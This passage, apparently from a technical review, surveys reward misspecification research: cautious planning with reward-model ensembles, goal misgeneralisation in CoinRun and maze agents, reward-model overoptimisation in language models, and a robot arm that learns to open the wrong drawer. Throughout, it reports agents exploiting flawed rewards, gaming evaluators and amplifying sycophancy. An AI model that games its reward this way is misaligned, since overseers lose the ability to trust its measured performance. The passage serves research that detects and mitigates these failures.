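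The "fifth" is also less certain than it looks. If the true average for one reward model were 0.81, the bottom of its interval, the cautious robot would have watered the plant only 7 per cent less. Mohammedalamen and Bowling give the ratio a very narrow interval, 0.19 to 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the wide interval for the single-model average they divide by. The consistency of the cautious robot's result is more convincing. Its interval is 0.69 to 0.80, so the heavy watering seen with single reward models seems to have disappeared.

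### What caution costs, and when it fails

Caution also made the robot slightly worse at tending plants. From 10-of-10 to 1-of-10, it watered ordinary plants about 12 per cent less in both halves, presumably because the models disagree somewhat about those too. It would also neglect an unfamiliar plant that needed water. Training took longer as well. The 500 reward models, at about ten minutes each, took 83 hours on a share of a graphics processor, while the robots in the earlier rooms trained in three hours.

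Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues built a driving game in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road during training. They then put obstacles on the road itself. Policies that planned for the average reward drove over them at almost full speed, because every label about the road had favoured driving fast. The cautious policies, which planned for the worst, drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the reward models in the ensemble applied the ditches' collision penalty to the road too. Without any such models, planning for the worst would not have slowed the car.

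The same dependence appears in their experiment with pictures. The software earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0 for a mistake, or it could choose an eleventh action that always earned 0.25. After training, they tested it on pictures of clothing, which match no digit. A policy based on a single network took the sure 0.25 less than 2 per cent of the time, while one that planned for the worst of 20 networks took it 89 per cent of the time. On letters, the second policy took it 68 per cent of the time, and the letters it treated as digits tended to look like digits, such as "o" or "s". On familiar digits, it took the sure reward 2 per cent of the time.

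Those high figures come from planning for each picture separately. When the software had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, it took the sure reward at most 29 per cent of the time. The worst network over thousands of pictures is not the worst for each of them, so the policy is less cautious about individual pictures. This is a concern for any robot that meets many kinds of unfamiliar object in one episode.

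Caution also needs labels. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, the researchers trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digit pictures, and the cautious policies stopped being cautious. The networks had not seen enough to agree that the eleventh action always pays about 0.25, so it no longer stood out as safe. With 10 per cent of the pictures, caution was even stronger than with all of them. The method works when the models agree about a safe option and disagree about the risky ones, and a designer can't take either for granted. If all 500 models had learned the weights that predict +0.4 for a cactus, the most cautious robot would have watered every cactus it found. Afrin and Shihab's point that disagreement cannot reveal an error common to all the models applies here too. (The next case meets the same limit in reward models for language models.)

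### The agent that ran past the coin

The earlier example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent that learned to go to the end of a level instead of to a coin, comes from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin.

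The agent's training fitted two wrong goals: running to the right and reaching the wall behind the coin. To find out which the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. That part had generalised differently from the part that chooses actions, although the two were trained together on the same rewards.

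The failure would have been easy to miss from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study of the same game, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. An agent that ignores coins completely gets them 55.50 per cent of the time, because they are often in its path. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect better dodging.

The coin agent and the plant-watering robot were both trained on rewards that fitted more than one goal. The robot constantly visited the right half of its room but saw no rewards there, while the coin agent saw all its rewards but never played a level where "get the coin" and "run right" required different actions. The coin problem is easier to fix because the game calculates the reward, so a designer only has to generate different levels. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went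 for the coin much more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

### How rare the separating levels can be

The two per cent threshold does not hold for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of separating levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and there are usually more chests than keys, so collecting every key usually helps. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept pursuing the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in the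 corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game.

Training can fail to teach a mouse to look for cheese if the cheese is away from the corner in only a small share of levels. Suppose each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 100 of 10,000 levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets a reward of 1 in 9,900 levels and perhaps nothing in the other 100, for an average of 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either this mouse or one that looks for cheese.

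Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore chose the training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the best reward possible there. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the 9,900 levels and up to 1 in the other 100. Software that keeps finding high-regret levels and training on them will soon be training the mouse mostly on levels where the cheese is not in the corner. The researchers also prove that if training brings an agent's worst-case regret to within a small margin of the minimum, its average reward on any mix of the available levels will be within the same margin of the best.

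In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent separating levels, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced one made edited copies of useful levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three games at every share above zero that was tested. But exact calculation is possible only in simple games. When the same method had to estimate the best possible reward from the mouse's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. There the mouse seldom did well in separating levels by chance, so the software underestimated the best possible reward and therefore estimated too little regret. With no separating levels at all, the methods had none to find unless their edits could create some.

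The main obstacle for a designer with few labels is that calculating regret requires a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the software finds a separating level, a reliable reward is available there. That holds in a maze game, but in the right half of the plant room, nobody can calculate how much the robot loses by watering a cactus until someone scores that action. Regret can help when revealing situations are rare but scored, while k-of-N planning is for situations that nobody will score.

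### Which goal an agent will learn

When several goals fit the feedback, it would help to know in advance which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others on one goal followed by a second. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, using 276 pairings, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

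For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. These scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of held-back pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second goal shared no features with the first. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

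The preference for shape may not carry over to other set-ups. In one maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It favoured colour over shape, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It simulates how the value of each feature changes during training, and training on one object raises the value of others according to how similarly the network represents them. They fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a real effect but explained little of the overall variation.

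A method like this could be useful where labels are scarce, because it needs records of what agents do but no human judgement of whether they were right. An engineer could use it to predict that a robot will water plants with code (1, 0, 0), and then collect a few labels for those plants. But Brown and Young tested only one type of network and one training algorithm, only in mazes, and trained each agent only once. Repeated runs are needed because results can vary widely between them. For the (1, 0, 0) plant, 30 runs of the same training left the average watering uncertain by a factor of ten.

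## A language model optimised against a reward model built from few comparisons

A language model can write thousands of answers to one prompt, far more than people can judge, so engineers use a reward model to pick out or reinforce the best ones. This favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Even if the overrated answers are too rare to appear among the labelled comparisons, they can make up most of the answers selected or reinforced.

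Suppose that one in 1,000 of a language model's outputs is bad, perhaps because it cites a source that doesn't exist, but that the reward model scores every bad output above every good one. Someone who labels 200 random outputs has an 82 per cent chance (0.999^200) of seeing no bad ones. If the language model then writes 1,000 answers to each prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score, users will see a bad answer whenever the 1,000 include at least one, which happens 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). With ten answers per prompt, the figure would be 1 per cent.

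The reward model in this example judges 99.9 per cent of outputs correctly and would pass almost any test on a random sample. Labelling the top-scored answers would reveal the error much more easily. Someone who checked the top-scored answers to three prompts would find at least one bad answer with probability 95 per cent. This is another reason to collect new labels on the current policy's outputs, as with the simulated robot.

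### Best-of-n and the distance from the initial policy

In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes it so that it is likely to write high-scoring outputs on the first attempt.

Both methods move the system's behaviour away from the initial policy, which is the language model before optimisation. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. They take the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the initial one, then average the natural logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs.

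For best-of-n, the distance depends only on n, as long as no outputs tie. Rank all possible outputs by predicted reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n × u^(n−1), and the logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

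In reinforcement learning, engineers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average predicted reward minus τ times the KL divergence between the current and initial policies. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Let p₀(y) be the initial probability of output y, p(y) its new probability and r(y) its predicted reward. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − τ log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − τ. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every output, because otherwise the policy could improve by moving probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Solving for p(y) gives

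p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, optimisation reweights each output by the exponential of its predicted reward.

Small errors in the reward model grow because of the exponential. If the reward model overrates an output by one point, the output's odds relative to correctly scored outputs rise by a factor of exp(1/τ), which is 2.7 when τ is 1 but 148 when τ is 0.2. If the bad output in the earlier example has a predicted reward of 10 and all the others have 0, the best policy produces the bad output 0.7 per cent of the time when τ is 5, 13 per cent when τ is 2, and 96 per cent when τ is 1.

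### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

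The small model's score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β) above its starting level, and returns to that level at twice that value of d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

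Larger reward models led to higher peak scores. The size of the language model made little difference to over-optimisation, since scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

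One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100, the small model scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Of 30,000, the small model's highest-scoring answer was about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Most people would probably prefer the sponge, so the gold score isn't quite the true objective either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want.

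Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model may keep raising its score for length well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward model would not explain the decline. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, then the true reward still rises, on average by half as much as the predicted reward.

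### How much more comparisons help

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size in the 2022 experiments did little better than chance. Beyond that, adding new comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. The average penalty on held-out comparisons shows the same pattern. Random guessing gives 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 to 0.655.

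The figure of 2,000 comparisons is not a general minimum, since the simulated robot learned its backflip from 900. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models needed as many comparisons as small ones, but they mention that some of their other internal findings contradicted this. They also found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a rule for the highest gain that a given number of comparisons can support. Their theory treats the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any one prompt. The best of N such draws is on average at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy within K nats of the initial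 one can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and may do harm if the reward model is imperfect. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score each time. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. According to this curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000. The exact shape is less certain, because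 a curve based on log M fitted the smallest reward model almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. The fit was also looser when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

These results are probably optimistic for anyone who has to use human labels, because each peak is the gold score at the best stopping point. An engineer without a gold model would have to find that point by asking people. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of covering more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

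### Penalties for distance and heavy-tailed errors

In the 2022 experiments, the distance penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better with a penalty than without one. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, an engineer setting the penalty needs to know the distance at which the gold score peaks, and finding it takes new labels.

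Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a distance penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a reward model overrates certain outputs by x points. The initial policy produces them with probability 1/x², and training raises this to 10/x without otherwise changing the policy's behaviour. The average predicted reward rises by about 10 points. If x is 1,000, the overrated outputs go from one in a million to one in 100, and the KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.08 nats. If x is a million, they go from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. In that case, the policy gains 10 points with almost no penalty, although 99.999 per cent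 of its outputs are no better than before. If the initial probability were e^(−x), which is light-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of nearly 10 nats at either value of x.

The exponential reweighting formula also fails when predicted rewards are heavy-tailed, because the weights add up to infinity and no value of Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit. But they note that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption. The invented source is an example. Its score has an upper limit, so the error isn't heavy-tailed, but the inflated score goes to a bad output, and strong optimisation still selects that output.

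Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors by examining the scores that Starling, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would move 13.35 nats from the initial policy, about as far as picking the best of 1.7 million outputs, and would gain only about 0.02 points. The penalty for moving away from the initial policy would therefore have made that exploit useless against this reward model. Kwa and colleagues still think that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors, and point out that capping the reward would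 prevent the worst case.

A penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point also restrains good changes as much as bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that engineers want the policy to move away from that point wherever they can be confident it will improve. The researchers found that better reward models and distance penalties complement each other.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

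An ensemble can remove errors that only some of its reward models make, depending on how it combines their scores. Suppose the best ordinary answer gets 1 from each of five reward models, while a bad answer gets 10 from one and 0 from the rest. The bad answer wins if the ensemble uses the mean, which is 2, but loses if it uses the median, which is 0, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which is −2. If all five models give the bad answer 10, it wins under every rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all three rules generally worked better than taking the lowest score.

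Adding reward models doesn't add labels. In the earlier example, there is an 82 per cent chance that five models trained on the same 200 labels all lack a label for the bad output. If each model had its own 200 labels, the chance that all five lacked one would be 37 per cent, the same as for a single model trained on 1,000. An ensemble trained on one set of labels helps only if its members extrapolate differently, as with the plant-watering robot.

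Eisenstein and colleagues built more varied ensembles by pretraining several language models from different random starting points and training a reward model from each. These ensembles generalised better than ones whose reward models shared the same pretraining, but pretraining several models is expensive. As reinforcement learning continued, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's new summaries. An engineer could watch for falling agreement as a sign that the policy is moving away from the labelled examples.

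The reward models still shared some errors, which led an assistant trained to be helpful to overuse formulaic answer formats. In another example, every member of an insufficiently varied ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

Afrin and Shihab distinguish two kinds of error that reward models can share. If every model overrates all the answers to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so selection is unaffected. When they all overrate particular answers, such as those in a certain format, selection can wrongly favour those answers. The amount added to all of a prompt's scores can also differ between models. These offsets are harmless if the ensemble takes the mean, but they can distort the median. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine the offsets, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that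 pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a recent failure of this kind. Its authors trained a language model on other models' evaluations of its solutions to school maths problems, without using the correct answers. Combining several evaluators made the reward smoother, but the share of correct answers still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found ways of writing that appealed to all of them.

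### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty that lowers an answer's score when the answer is novel to the reward model, unlike a distance penalty, which restrains the policy as a whole.

The method uses the reward model's hidden state, a list of numbers that one of its inner layers calculates from an answer. The researchers trained a second, usually smaller network to predict these numbers for answers the language model had written. Its predictions are accurate for typical answers and poor for unusual ones. When choosing among n answers, the software subtracts λ times the squared prediction error from each answer's predicted reward, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Training the second network requires prompts but no human labels.

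Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of problems with known answers: GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and BBH-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks outside maths). They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n, then at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with novelty penalty | Novelty penalty alone |
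|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The first column shows the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, but measured by correct answers instead of by another reward model. On GSM8K, the penalty nearly removed the fall. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5 per cent improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this relative figure compares their method's peak with the reward model's result at 512 samples. When both use 512 samples, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points.

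In one GSM8K problem about laundry done by Sarah, David and Raymond, Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Among 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to a long one that halved David's share instead of Sarah's and ignored the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved this answer to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. The gain on GSM8K may therefore come partly from better formatting, since typical answers follow the required format.

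The combined method's accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent on BBH-Hard, and the novelty penalty alone did best on both harder sets. This is surprising, because the penalty is based only on what typical answers look like, not on which answers are correct. The reward model's preferences must have made results worse on BBH-Hard, where only 1.7 per cent of its choices from 512 answers were right.

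The method depends on choices that are hard to make without labels. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5 per cent with λ = 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with λ = 0.8, but finding out which value is better requires knowing the right answers. A larger second network predicted the hidden state more accurately but gave worse results, apparently because it also predicted strange answers well. The penalty can't remove common errors, because a mistake that appears in, for instance, one answer in five will look familiar. It also counts against good answers that happen to be unusual.

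### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Some reward errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the type of reinforcement learning that engineers mostly use for language models. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a preference score that determines its probability, and training changes this score at the rate

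(probability of the output) × (its predicted reward − the policy's average predicted reward).

Optimisation lowers the probability of outputs whose predicted reward is below average. Scoring a poor output too low, whether slightly or greatly, makes little difference. The error matters only if the output was among the best.

Errors on very rare outputs are also harmless early in training, because training raises an output's probability at a rate proportional to that probability. An output with a probability of one in 1,000 gains little at first, even with the highest possible reward, but best-of-1,000 would select it 63 per cent of the time. An engineer who has checked a reward model by training a policy on it therefore can't assume that the reward model is safe for best-of-n selection.

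Whether rare outputs stay harmless also depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a reward model that has errors only on rare outputs. They prove that the two policies stay close for a time T if those outputs are rare enough at the start, but the allowed initial probability shrinks exponentially as T grows. In their simplest setting, with rewards between −1 and 1, guaranteeing that the policies differ by at most 1 per cent at T = 1 requires an initial probability below about one in 2.2 million. This is very conservative, since in a toy problem with two outputs, a probability that starts at one in 1,000 would hardly have changed by then. However, a long enough run can still make the output common, as the reweighting formula predicts for a weak penalty.

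Some reward model errors speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.5 and an initial probability of 30 per cent, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, and all the others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16. Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's preference score grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about a twelfth as fast. The policy shifts towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near such answers arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the best answer has an above-average reward, and its probability grows from the start.

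This result concerns training speed and doesn't show that giving mediocre answers low scores is generally safe. If the language model never writes the best answer, a reward model that rejects mediocre ones leaves it with nothing to learn from. The proofs also assume a single prompt and a much simpler model than a real neural network. But Shang and colleagues found related effects in practice, where giving credit for partly correct answers could slow training if the initial model was much more likely to write those than fully correct ones.

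Their analysis also affects how engineers should test a reward model. The usual test counts how often the model ranks a pair of answers correctly and treats all mistakes as equally serious. Shang and colleagues devised versions that give more weight to the mistakes most likely to mislead training. Across several datasets and model families, these versions typically predicted the trained language model's performance better than plain accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so people would still need to check what the trained model writes.

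## A robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored its attempts from camera images. The arm kept getting better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the upper one by mistake more often. Its rising success rate gave no warning of this fault, whereas in the experiments with language models, over-optimisation gave some warning because it eventually lowered the true score.

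### A reward model that watches the robot

Reinforcement learning on a robot needs a score for every attempt, and one training run in *RoboReward* (2026) had 5,040 attempts. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues argue in the paper that the need for people to score attempts, or to write and tune a reward by hand, has severely limited this kind of training. A visual reward model replaces the person by scoring each attempt from images and the instruction.

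Luo and colleagues tested two such models. One was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained on over a million recordings of robots and people doing tasks. It learned partly from comparisons that software generated without further human annotation. For example, the software ranks a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, and treats a recording of one task as a failure at another. When a robot learns with Robometer, a person only has to reset the scene between attempts.

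The other was RoboReward-8B, which learned from 45,072 scored recordings. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made some by pairing successful recordings with instructions the robot hadn't carried out, or by cutting the recordings short. In their own test on a real arm, training raised success at opening a drawer from 10 per cent to 90 per cent with a person's verdicts and to 80 per cent with RoboReward-8B's. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey, success was 75 per cent with the person and 50 per cent with the model.

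In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as opening the wrong drawer if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The arm was controlled by a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random noise in steps into a short series of movements. Trained only on demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.

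Luo and colleagues then trained this policy five times with Robometer's predicted probability of success as the reward. In five control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The simulator also labelled the outcome of every test attempt, independently of the reward models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
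|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control's small rise in wrong-drawer failures could be chance. Three more runs of each kind brought the total to eight each, and every Robometer run ended with more of these failures than any control run, so Robometer's rise is almost certainly not chance.

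The gain in success was also smaller than it seemed, because an attempt that opened both drawers counted as a success. Over the eight runs, the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer without pulling out the upper one rose by 4.8 points with Robometer, compared with 10.8 in the control.

The published recipe in the table rewards predicted progress and ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. On drawer attempts from a related experiment, Luo and colleagues found that the prediction passed that threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of successes.

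They also ran the trained policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Over 120 attempts, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0 per cent for those from the control. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent in the control. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is 4.2 to 25.0 points, so it is fairly certain that Robometer led to more of these failures than the control, though how many more is uncertain.

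### An accuracy of 0.85 that hid the fault

Before training, engineers usually check that a reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.1, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

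On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But it was only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, and 0.914 when they compared successes with all the other failures. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

AUROC (all failures) = λ × AUROC (wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other failures),

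where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or 0.170. The formula then gives 0.170 × 0.539 + 0.830 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The wrong-drawer failures carry too little weight to change the overall AUROC much. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored them all above every success, and only 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success. Testing Robometer on ten times as many attempts would have given a more precise figure of about 0.85 but still hidden the problem.

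Medical researchers had already seen this effect. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) points out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of tumour, and reports performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets. Training a robot on a flawed reward can make the wrongly scored cases more common, whereas a diagnostic model does not change how many tumours of each kind there are.

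Lee and colleagues had reason to recommend accuracy as a guide. In three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out recordings led to higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer results are consistent with this, since the arm's success rate also rose. But the arm's behavior when it failed got worse, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

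Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential reweighting formula from the previous case, applied to a robot's attempts instead of a language model's outputs. Let p₀(c) be the initial share of attempts with outcome c, and p(c) the share after optimisation. When optimisation is weak, so that τ is large, the formula reduces to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × (1 + (average reward for c − average reward for all attempts) / τ).

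An outcome therefore becomes more frequent if it scores above average, even if others score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's mistakes.

Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome and τ were 0.5, the full exponential formula would raise successes from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent.

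A reward model with a perfect AUROC could have the same effect. If every success scored 0.9, every wrong-drawer failure 0.6 and every other failure 0.18, the AUROC would be 1. But the average score over all attempts would be only 0.36, so opening the wrong drawer would still become more frequent at first. It would become rarer only once optimisation was strong enough for successes to displace it. An engineer therefore has to check how far the bad outcome scores above the policy's ordinary failures, as well as how well the model ranks successes.

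Luo and colleagues used the actual scores and set τ to match the gain in reward that training achieved. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula underestimated the increase in failures, perhaps because it can only reweight behaviour that the initial policy already shows, while training also creates new behaviour.

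Stronger optimisation can make the fault obvious. In a simpler version of the experiment, the network stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise sequences to feed it. In one run with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a similar failure in the Assemble-Nut task, where the predicted reward kept rising but the robot never completed the task. An engineer who tracks success would notice either failure. The fault is harder to notice after the moderate training in the main drawer experiment, because the success rate improves.

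However, the fault doesn't appear under every reward and task. In the simpler version, acting on the wrong object became reliably more frequent in 11 of 29 combinations of training run and test condition. This increase occurred in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older visual reward model.

### A prediction made before training

Engineers can apply the rule before they train anything, since it needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby.

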